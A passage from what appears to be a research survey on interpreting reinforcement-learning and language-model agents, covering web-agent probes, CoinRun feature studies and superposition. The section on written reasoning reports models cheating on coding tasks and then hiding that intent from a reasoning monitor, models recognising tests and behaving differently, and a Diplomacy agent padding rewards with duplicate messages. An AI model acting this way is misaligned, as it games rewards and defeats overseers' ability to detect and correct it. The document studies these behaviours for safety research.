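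Many language-model agents also write out their reasoning before they act, which is evidence that AlphaZero and the maze agent cannot provide. Researchers can study this reasoning, the agent's activations, or both.

### A web agent that uses buttons that do not exist

Web agents commonly choose actions that the page does not offer. Aghzal and colleagues studied this fault by running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on live websites. At each step, they listed the available actions in the prompt and instructed the model to choose one. Over 300 episodes the model took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were not on the list. In one episode, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. It tried to type into a search box that did not exist, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

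The logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela, gives some idea of what goes wrong when the model invents actions. In the later layers, the invented actions tended to converge on general words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". The Chinese word for "search" often came first. The model seems to settle on something that websites usually have, whether or not the current site has it.

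Aghzal and colleagues trained linear probes on some episodes to predict whether the model would invent an action, and tested them on others. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an 80% chance of scoring an invented action higher than a valid one, where guessing would give 50%. The probe may partly detect the kind of page on which the model tends to go wrong, such as one without a search box, so this result does not necessarily mean that the model has already decided what to do.

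Steering worked better than one might expect from the probe's accuracy. When the researchers shifted the activations along a probe's direction, just as the model began to specify the page element, they corrected 85% of the invented actions and made 7% of the valid ones invalid. At those rates, the share of invented actions would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. A corrected action exists on the page, but it may not help with the task.

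The direction also depended on how the prompt was laid out. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON format to a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate and steering became much less effective. The cheese vector had a similar weakness, but it failed when the cheese had moved, whereas these methods got worse even though the available actions were the same.

Aghzal and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible for the invented actions. They strengthened attention heads and weakened feed-forward layers in many combinations. The best combination corrected 8.9% of the invented actions but made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid, which would reduce the overall rate of invented actions from 32.6% to about 31%. Disturbing one component at a time could also make valid actions invalid, but the results were often gibberish, unlike the plausible actions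 the model normally invents.

They had more success finding which part of the prompt mattered. In cases where the model wrote "Search", adding random noise to its representation of the action list lowered the probability of that word to 0.33. The probability stayed at 0.67 when they did the same to the task description. The list therefore contributes to the mistake, but they could not determine which of its properties is responsible. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier and could copy it from the record of its actions even when the list was unreadable.

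An SAE trained on ordinary text did not help either, because the features that best separated invented actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words. Aghzal and colleagues rightly call their explanation partial. They found information that predicts the fault and a way to prevent most of it, but they did not find the steps that lead the model to choose a button that doesn't exist.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

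AlphaZero learned everything it knows about chess by reinforcement learning. A language model learns a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, so it is not obvious how much of its behaviour the rewards explain. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve maths problems. The model was not an agent, since it answered each problem in a single response, but companies use the same kind of training to produce agents.

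They wanted to follow individual features through training. Separate SAEs for each stage would not work, because feature 500 in one SAE has nothing to do with feature 500 in the next. Du and colleagues therefore pooled activations from the original model and its later versions, 13 checkpoints in all, and trained a single SAE per layer on the whole pool. They measured the change in each feature f as

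Δ = ā(final) − ā(original)

where ā is the feature's average activation. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the largest changes were close to the output. At layer 6 the biggest was 0.013, compared with 0.060 at layer 27.

The features that grew stronger mostly represented arithmetic symbols, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker. This suggests that the model had mainly learned to set out its answers differently. The scores Du and colleagues used support that. Training improved the strict score, which required the correct answer in the required format, far more than the lenient score, which ignored the format.

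To test whether the features caused the improvement, they added the strengthened features to the original model's activations.

| | Original model | Original model, steered | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| In the required format | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

According to the paper's summary, steering recovered around 80% of the improvement, but by these figures it recovered all of it. Steering in random directions did not have the same effect. These results are good evidence about formatting but less informative about reasoning, because layer 27 is so near the output that changes there can easily alter which symbols the model writes without affecting how it solves the problem.

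After 2,000 more training steps, the model's lenient score in mathematics rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the model needed for arithmetic, since removing them greatly reduced its accuracy. Adding the same features to the original model recovered only a little of the gain. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends on a computation that continues from one step to the next, which a fixed vector cannot supply.

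If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, then explaining a language-model agent mainly means explaining what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers studying AlphaZero never had to do this. But the evidence for that premise comes from short training runs with a small model, and agents that learn by reward over long tasks may change much more.

### Describing how Diplomacy agents change during training

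In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger agent on a much longer task. They trained Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. Their two training runs produced 6,400 records of play.

Yan and colleagues also used an SAE from a different model, Google's Gemma, which processed the agent's messages and reasoning. They used the SAE's features as labels for this text and looked for labels that became more or less common as the agent's training went on. This method can show how the agent's behaviour changed, but not which of the agent's activations produced it.

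Single features were often too specific to be useful, so a language model grouped similar ones into broader descriptions, such as "adopts a Napoleonic persona". For comparison, other language models summarised the records directly. Three experts judged whether each description was interpretable and whether it was helpful, without knowing which method had produced it. Yan and colleagues also tested whether a description helped language-model judges tell which of two short excerpts came from earlier in training.

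| Source of the description | Interpretable (0 to 1) | Helpful (0 to 1) | Descriptions that significantly helped the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 0.86 | 0.90 | 21% |
| Groups of SAE features | 0.83 | 0.85 | 90% |
| Single SAE features | 0.72 | 0.63 | 45% |

The descriptions that experts liked best were the least useful in practice. In a second study, 32 people attempted the same task as the judges. A description of the agent dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28. The test favours SAE features, because one excerpt in each pair came from a passage where the feature was active, and a summary of strategy over a whole game is hard to apply to a 250-token excerpt. Even so, the results suggest that explanations should not be judged by how convincing they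 seem.

Some of the findings were useful. The agent earned a small reward for each message, and the features showed that it had begun sending duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. In a run that failed to improve, use of the tool for ending a game phase began to lag three batches before any difference appeared in the rewards.

Yan and colleagues also put ten of the descriptions into the prompt of an untrained agent, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, but with ten games in each group, the spreads they give imply a value of about 0.06.

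### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading an agent's reasoning is much easier than decoding its activations. Developers use the reasoning to detect misbehaviour, including shortcuts, which are ways of earning reward without doing a task as intended. But training can change a model's written reasoning without changing its behaviour.

*OpenAI Scientists' Efforts to Make an AI Lie and Cheat Less Backfired* (Landymore, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model working on coding tasks often stated openly in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. Another model, GPT-4o, was good at catching the cheating by reading this reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model in training for writing such things, it continued to cheat but learned to leave its intention out of the reasoning, so GPT-4o could no longer detect the cheating. A model can avoid such a penalty equally well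 by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the cheating had stopped. Google avoids training its models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning, in order to keep that reasoning useful, according to a safety report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Researchers can trust the reasoning only if they know what the training penalised and have another way to detect shortcuts.

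Even without such a penalty, the reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These percentages may make the reasoning look less faithful than it is. Zaman and Srivastava later found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

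The reasoning can also mislead whoever checks it. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result, and that in other experiments the reasoning helped monitors find problems they would otherwise have missed.

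However, models seem to be bad at disguising their reasoning on request. *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about how to write its reasoning only 0.3% of the time when the reasoning was long. This makes deliberate concealment less likely, but in OpenAI's earlier experiment, training altered the model's reasoning directly, so concealment did not depend on this skill.

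Researchers therefore have to check written reasoning as they would a successful probe, by changing something and seeing whether the action changes too, as Anthropic did with the hints.

### How laboratories use interpretability on their own models

Anthropic says it looks inside its models partly because it has doubts about their written reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. It now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning and finding the causes of past incidents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced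 a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

Both changes suggest that the laboratories do not expect to recover complete algorithms from their models soon, but the laboratories can still learn useful things without complete algorithms. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition inside the network, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time, Nanda and colleagues report. The intervention may have disturbed the model in other ways, so 8% is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave in real use. But the experiment showed that the original result of zero could not be trusted, which the model's behaviour alone had not revealed.

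Google also runs probes while people use the model, according to Mowshowitz, who lists them alongside programs that read the model's reasoning. A probe can be useful for this even if nobody knows how the network computes what the probe detects, but it has to keep working when the inputs change, and it may not, as Aghzal's numbered list shows.

### From single actions to whole tasks

Researchers have found identifiable information in language models at least as readily as in game-playing agents. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, as Mowshowitz reports in *I Can See Everything* (2026). But feature labels have often turned out to be too simple. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic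 Interpretability Techniques* (2026) gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no clear connection.

There is also good evidence that some of this information affects behaviour. Aghzal's steering had a larger effect than many of the interventions on robots, and it worked on live websites not designed for the experiment.

The biggest difference from narrow agents is in how much of the agent's algorithm researchers have recovered. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks out possible rhymes before it starts a line of poetry, and that these shape the line. This is a real mechanism in a commercial model, but it explains the planning of only one line. Taufeeque and colleagues explained how a Sokoban agent forms a plan for an entire level, and no one has done anything similar for a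 language model that books a trip or repairs a program.

Aghzal and colleagues attribute this partly to an agent's constantly changing situation. When they deleted the valid action that the model had chosen, it invented an action only 38% of the time. At the next step, it chose the same action in both the original and altered runs in only 28% of cases, and after that the two runs were no longer comparable. A Sokoban board also changes after a different move, but Taufeeque and colleagues could still explain the agent because it applies the same weights to a complete view of the board at every step. A language model's weights stay the same too, but the information it needs may be anywhere in a long and growing history.

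Live websites make the problem worse because researchers cannot restore them to an earlier state. With saved copies, they could remove one button and rerun the same step, as they can with a box in Sokoban. This would help explain single decisions, but not how dozens of decisions fit together.

Predictions are similarly short-range. Aghzal's probe predicts a fault in the next action, and does so reliably only when the prompt has a familiar layout. Predicting what an agent will do over a long task is harder, and tests of its behaviour may mislead if the model can recognise them. Exame reports that in one OpenAI test, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI examined. The maze agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

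## An experiment on training variety and interpretability

Narrow and generalist agents differ in many ways, so a better experiment would change one thing about an agent's training and keep the rest fixed. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) came close to this in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained the same network on the same game, varying the number of levels from 100 to 100,000, and rated how many of its features they could interpret.

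The game was CoinRun, in which Langosco and colleagues later found goal misgeneralization. The player runs and jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels by rearranging the same few kinds of object. The network sees one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and outputs a probability for each action and a value estimate. The coin is the only source of reward, so the value estimate is roughly the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level.

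### Finding object detectors in a hidden layer

Hilton and colleagues began with an agent that saw a newly generated level every time. They concentrated on the third of its five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, and calculated how much each activation there raised or lowered the value estimate. This is called attribution. If a stands for the layer's activations and F for the rest of the network, which turns them into a value estimate, then

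attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

The integral averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. Suppose an activation of 2 represents a coin, and the value estimate rises by 0.3 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 but doesn't change after that. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the gradient alone would make the coin look irrelevant. The average gradient is 0.15, so the attribution is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, which is the coin's whole contribution.

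A single frame still produces far too many attributions to read. To summarise them, Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They collected attributions from a few thousand frames in a table M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel, and looked for two smaller tables whose product was close to it:

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a pattern across the 32 channels, and W records how strongly each pattern occurs at each position. Neither table can contain negative numbers, so patterns cannot cancel each other out. Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most of the patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel. Hilton and colleagues could label several of them by looking at the parts of the screen where each was strongest. The labels included a buzzsaw, a coin and an enemy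 moving left.

The labels helped explain some of the network's mistakes. In one case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin detector responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Attribution maps, like other saliency maps, can only suggest an explanation. Hilton and colleagues therefore tested two of their labels by editing the network's weights. If v is the pattern for buzzsaws, the matrix

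P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes whatever part of the activations lies along v. With two channels and v = (1, 0), for example, it turns activations of (3, 2) into (0, 2). Building P into the weights of the next layer stops that layer from receiving the buzzsaw signal. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had hit when it failed.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
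|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

After the first edit, the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often but avoided everything else as well as before. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn around. The researchers had found these features through the value estimate, but the collisions show that the agent's choice of actions depends on them too.

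The edit made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. Failures from buzzsaws rose by 12.39 percentage points, compared with 31.83 when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the edit had about 39% of the effect of complete blindness. By repeating the edit, Hilton and colleagues could raise this to about 50% before they damaged the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws, just as the maze agent had other ways to detect cheese.

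### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found clear features almost only in the third layer, where the network represents objects. CoinRun rearranges objects from level to level, but its small visual details come from a fixed set of drawings, and the features in earlier layers seemed to be memorized arrangements of colour. The game's rules never change either, and the features in later layers were mixtures of objects that the researchers could not decipher.

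This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which is that interpretable features "tend to arise" at a given level of abstraction "if and only if ..." at that level. Levels of abstraction include small visual details, objects and rules.

The argument for "only if" is that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general. A network trained on the same 100 levels can do well by memorizing them, so training does not push it towards general features. Hilton and colleagues meant the "if" less strictly. Variety alone cannot guarantee an interpretable feature, because the feature also has to be useful for the task. They expected variety to be enough in most cases because they thought a lack of it is usually what prevents a network from generalizing.

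The match between objects and the third layer is suggestive, but it also depended on the network's design. When Hilton and colleagues used 12 convolutional layers instead of five, with the game equally varied, the object features were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable ones.

### What happened with fewer levels

To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features from each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. The raters considered whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows results averaged across the two networks and, for interpretability, across the two researchers' ratings.

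| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 99.6% | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

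The increase from about 14% to 84% is too large and steady to come from differences between the two raters. All the networks completed nearly all their training levels, so they would have looked almost the same on those levels, and a failure to learn the game doesn't explain why some were less interpretable.

However, interpretability did not rise in proportion to success on new levels. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success rose by 11 percentage points while interpretability, if anything, fell. Between 3,000 and 10,000, success rose by only 7 points but interpretability almost doubled. The early fall is probably noise, because it depends on one researcher's rating of 52.5% for a network trained on 100 levels, which the other researcher rated at 8.75%.

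Hilton and colleagues called these results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels, because a network's value estimate rises smoothly towards the end of a level it has memorized. Rating was tedious, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it.

Their definition of "interpretable" is a bigger problem. A feature scored badly if it responded to the background, since the background should not matter in CoinRun. But the networks trained on 100 levels seem to have used background objects to track the agent's progress through a level. "This feature recognises a particular place in level 12" would be a good explanation of such a feature, yet the feature would still score badly. Part of the link between interpretability and generalisation is therefore built into the ratings. Swann and colleagues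 avoided this in their study of robot policies by asking separately whether a feature was interpretable and whether it was general.

Feature visualization, another interpretability method, failed even on the agent trained with the most variety. It starts with a random image and adjusts it until a chosen feature responds strongly. This works well for networks that classify photographs, but here it produced only clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues tried retraining the agent with randomly generated drawings for the objects and adding noise to the images, but neither helped. They suggested that an agent can win CoinRun by recognising small groups of pixels, so more visual variety may not force it to learn richer features. If so, how much variety a network needs depends on what it must detect to do the task.

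### A reward network that stayed opaque

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, studied other networks trained on CoinRun and could not explain them. These networks predicted the reward from two consecutive frames rather than playing the game. The reward was 10 if the player had just reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The training and test data came from 9,925 episodes played by a trained agent. Two networks, trained for 15 and 40 passes through the data, had mean squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

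Those scores suggest that the networks had learned to recognise the player touching the coin, but their predictions on altered images do not.

| Input | Correct reward | Prediction after 15 passes | Prediction after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player reaches the coin as usual | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Player and coin moved to the left | 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Player jumps up to a coin overhead | 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
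| Two identical frames of random pixels | None | 9.9 | 70.5 |

Filan also trained linear probes to read the distance between the player and the coin. On frames where both were visible, the best probe had about half the error of always guessing the average distance. This was too inaccurate to explain how the networks could detect when the player touched the coin. Filan then optimised images to produce a high predicted reward. The predictions reached the hundreds, but the images looked like coloured noise. Training one network to predict no reward for such images mostly stopped it from predicting reward for random pixels, but it still predicted almost none for a coin overhead. Filan concluded that the tools had revealed the networks' mistakes but not how the networks worked.

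These networks had one narrow task and were trained on thousands of episodes, so a narrow task does not make a network transparent. But they are not a clear exception to the diversity hypothesis. CoinRun varies the route to the coin but always puts the coin at the end of the level, so a network can do without a general concept of touching it. The reward networks also had many more channels than Hilton's agent and learned from labelled examples instead of by playing. Filan did not try Hilton's combination of attribution and NMF, which might have found coin and player detectors that a probe for distance would miss.

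### Later work on the same games

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with different numbers of levels. *200 COP in MI: Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* names the CoinRun study as one of the two main attempts to reverse-engineer such agents. It proposes about twenty follow-up projects on reinforcement learning, but none would test the diversity hypothesis.

CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. Studies of other Procgen agents bear on the hypothesis only indirectly. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) added a network component that groups situations with similar meanings, and people judged the groups in four games. But they trained a separate agent for each game and did not vary the number of levels. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* trained CoinRun agents on only 10 levels, which should make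 them hard to interpret if the hypothesis is right. The curious agent's saliency maps nevertheless came to highlight platform edges and collectable items. This is a weak counterexample, because a network that has memorized 10 levels might also respond to platform edges. The paper's scores for how well each agent organizes what it sees don't help either, because they come from a separate network trained on the frames the agent collected.

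*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that an agent needed an unlimited supply of levels to learn the key-collecting game Heist. Linear probes on the agent's middle layers identified its current target with 97% to 99% accuracy. Varied levels had made this information easy to read, even though the agent used the same channels for all four targets. Craftax also has varied worlds, but probing its agent revealed no more about goals than the raw observations did. *Searching for Goals* points out that the observation and inventory often made the best next step obvious, so the agent may have had little need to represent a goal separately.

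### Many levels are not many games

All of Hilton's agents were narrow. In CoinRun, for example, a buzzsaw is dangerous in every level, and the jump button always makes the player jump. An agent that plays many games may have to treat similar objects differently depending on the game. It might learn broader features, such as "obstacle", that work in every game. Or it might recognise the game first and then use features specific to that game, which would leave researchers with many small networks to explain instead of one.

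Hilton and colleagues wrote that, if the hypothesis is correct, agents may become easier to interpret as their tasks become more complex. But a large number of tasks does not guarantee variety within each one. A robot policy trained on 40 tasks in fixed scenes could have the same problem as an agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels, and π0.5's trouble with moved objects is consistent with that.

Some experiments have varied the number of tasks, but with small networks that learned from correct answers. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) gives a reason to expect more tasks to help. A network with one task can discard everything about its input that the task doesn't require, whereas a network with several has to keep more of it. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) found that networks trained on more tasks generalised better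 to unfamiliar inputs, and that linear probes could cleanly read the factors used to generate the inputs. This required the tasks together to depend on all of those factors. The tasks were all questions about the same few factors, which is much less variety than a robot or a web agent has to deal with.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) measured something closer to explanation, the number of different accounts of a network's computation that pass the usual tests. These accounts can contradict one another, so a network with many of them has no single clear explanation. The paper used tiny networks trained to compute between one and six logic gates, such as AND and OR, from the same two inputs. The number of accounts fell as the networks learned more gates, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. In this case, more tasks made the explanation less ambiguous, though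 not necessarily easier to find in a network of realistic size.

The closest work in reinforcement learning is *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained agents to control many simulated bodies. When the agents also learned to predict what would happen next, their activations for different tasks formed more distinct groups. Like Gato's clusters, these groups show that a network distinguishes its tasks, but they don't show that anyone can interpret its features. The result also shows that changing the training method can reorganise a network's activations even when its tasks stay the same.

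No published study appears to have trained reinforcement-learning agents on different numbers of games and measured how interpretable they became.

### What a direct test would look like

Procgen would suit such a test. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the 16 games all use 64-by-64-pixel colour images and the same 15 actions. One network could therefore play them all without any change to its design. The games also run quickly, at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core.

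Researchers could train one agent on 16,000 levels of CoinRun and another on 16,000 levels of every game. Any difference in how well they could interpret the two agents' CoinRun features would then come from the additional games, not from less variety within CoinRun. A third agent could train on 1,000 levels of each game, for the same total of 16,000 levels as the CoinRun-only agent. In Hilton's experiment, most features were not interpretable when an agent trained on only 1,000 levels of CoinRun, so the third agent would show whether variety between games can make up for a lack of variety within each one.

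An agent that divides its time among 16 games gets less practice at CoinRun, so the researchers should compare versions that do equally well on new CoinRun levels. They should also repeat the experiment with a much wider network. The features for 16 games may not fit into 32 channels without superposition, and the resulting overlap between features would be due as much to the network's size as to the agent's generality.

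Each condition would need several training runs, because two agents that play equally well might differ in interpretability for reasons unrelated to the number of games they were trained on. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models deliberately trained to have a known quirk. Changing how the training text was produced substantially changed how easily interpretability methods could detect the quirk, even when the quirk was equally strong.

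The best measure would be Hilton's blinding test, because it needs no opinion about what counts as interpretable. For each kind of object, the researchers would remove the matching feature and calculate

blindness = (failures after the edit − original failures) / (failures with the object invisible − original failures)

For buzzsaws in Hilton's agent, this is the 39% calculated above. They would also have to check that the edited agent still avoided other objects and could still play the other 15 games.

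The experiment could cover more features by using the game's record of where every object is. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does something similar for agents that sort shapes into buckets. It trains a sparse autoencoder and checks how many of the decisions involving a concept are covered by features that respond to little else. Human raters would still be useful for features that match nothing in that record. If time is limited, they should rate many features once instead of a few repeatedly. Rating this way gave a better estimate of a whole network's score in a pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), which examines vision networks. The raters should not see value estimates, because these revealed the number of levels in Hilton's study.

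If generality itself makes agents harder to interpret, the agents trained on 16 games should score lower on interpretability than the CoinRun specialist, even when the network is wide and they play CoinRun equally well. If they score lower only in the narrow network, lack of space is the more likely cause. If the diversity hypothesis extends from levels to games, they should score at least as high as the specialist, and might have clear features in the later layers, where Hilton and colleagues found only mixtures.

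## Is the gap fundamental? Theoretical arguments and rival explanations

Until someone runs an experiment like this on Procgen, the case that generality causes the transparency gap rests on theoretical arguments and imperfect comparisons between existing agents. It also depends on what people mean by calling the gap fundamental.

People who call the gap fundamental could mean that explaining a generalist agent is impossible in principle. They could also mean that it is possible, but that the work required grows with generality faster than researchers' ability to do it. Or they could mean only that the gap is large and persistent, in which case it may result from present circumstances, such as which researchers have access to which networks, and would shrink if those changed.

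The claim that generalist agents are impossible to interpret is hard to defend, because researchers can record every number in a network and rerun it as often as they like. But a short explanation may not exist. If an agent had memorized a million unrelated facts, a complete account of it would need about a million entries. This limits only how brief the account can be, and it applies to a chess network full of special cases as much as to a generalist robot.

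A more serious possibility is that interpretation takes increasing effort. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. The gap could widen even as understanding improves, if capabilities improve faster. However, they attribute this risk to scale and capability, and not specifically to the number of tasks a model performs.

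### Can anyone list an open-ended agent's concepts?

A probe tests for a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. McGrath and colleagues could take their concepts from a chess engine, but no one could write a complete list of concepts for an agent that might repair a program or book a flight. If an explanation required such a list, generalist agents would be impossible to explain.

Interpretability does not always require a list of concepts chosen in advance. Sharkey and colleagues contrast concept-based interpretability, which starts with such a list and looks for matching parts of the network, with reverse engineering, which starts with the parts and works out what each one does. Taufeeque and colleagues found the Sokoban agent's path channels by examining all its channels, and sparse autoencoders produce features that nobody has named in advance.

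Lists of concepts also fail for networks with a single task, because these networks can use concepts that hardly anyone would have listed. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect. Image classifiers have learned to identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them.

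Researchers who work without a list still have to name the features they find and check the names, and some of the usual checks are lax. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Korznikov and colleagues, who kept the directions in some sparse autoencoders close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An agent with more features would need more naming and checking, so the argument about lists gives some support to the claim that interpretation would take more work, but none to the claim that it would be impossible.

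### Superposition: more features than dimensions

A layer with a single activation h is enough to show how superposition works. Suppose the network needs two features, f₁ and f₂, each of which is either 0 or 1. It can store both as

h = f₁ − f₂

h is 1 if only the first feature is present and −1 if only the second is. A later layer can recover f₁ by replacing negative values of h with zero, and f₂ by doing the same to −h. This fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0, as if neither were. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in one input in 10,000, so the network loses very little. If each occurs in half of all inputs, they occur together in a quarter of them.

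The best possible linear probe on h has an r² of 0.5 for each feature, however rare the features are, while the network's own method has an r² of about 0.99 when each feature occurs in 1% of inputs. A low probe score can therefore mean that a feature is in superposition rather than absent from the network.

This matters for generality because new tasks usually bring new features. A layer with two activations can represent two features in perpendicular directions. If a new task adds a third feature, the network might space the directions 120 degrees apart. A feature with a value of 1 then reads as 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, and the network can discard the negative values. With five features, 72 degrees apart, the same feature also reads as 0.31 along the two nearest directions, even when the features they represent are absent. The network can subtract 0.31 from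 every reading to remove these false readings, but the real feature then shrinks to 0.69. If developers keep training a layer of fixed width on more tasks, its features become harder to separate.

There is little direct evidence on how the number of tasks affects interpretability. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) compares networks trained on two tasks with networks trained on three. Reconstructing the two-task networks took 5 to 10 directions, depending on a training setting, while the three-task networks took 3 to 8. The paper calls this consistent with stronger pressure towards superposition. But the two ranges overlap, and the directions summarise how the parameters moved during training, not which features the activations contain.

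The best reply is that an agent can have more features without having more of them active at once. In the theoretical results that Shi and colleagues review, the width a layer needs depends mainly on the number of active features, k. For one linear map to read back every combination of k active features, the width has to grow almost as fast as k². Nonlinear methods can succeed with a width roughly proportional to k. With 10 active features, ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear map needs 100 dimensions and nonlinear methods need 10. Adding hundreds of tasks need not increase k much, since an agent usually does one task at a time. This reply is incomplete because computing with features takes more room than storing them, at least in some families of simple logical tasks, though generalist networks are usually wider as well.

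Narrow networks also have superposition, including the chess network that Lin and colleagues studied. More tasks may well increase superposition, but there is no sign of a point at which features become impossible to separate.

### Explanations that hold for only one task

Suppose f₁ in the example occurs only in chess and f₂ only in a driving game, so they never interfere. While the agent plays chess, h is f₁, and a linear probe trained on chess positions would be perfect. In the driving game, h is −f₂, so the same probe's output would be meaningless, and a steering vector made for chess would change something unrelated. A researcher who studied only chess would have no way to see this.

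Similarly, in a real network, the probes that Aghzal and colleagues trained on a web agent became much less accurate when the list of actions had a different layout. If every goal needed its own explanation, explaining an agent would be infeasible. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) counts the goals that can be built in a simple formal world by putting subgoals in sequence and joining the sequences with "or". The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with sequence length.

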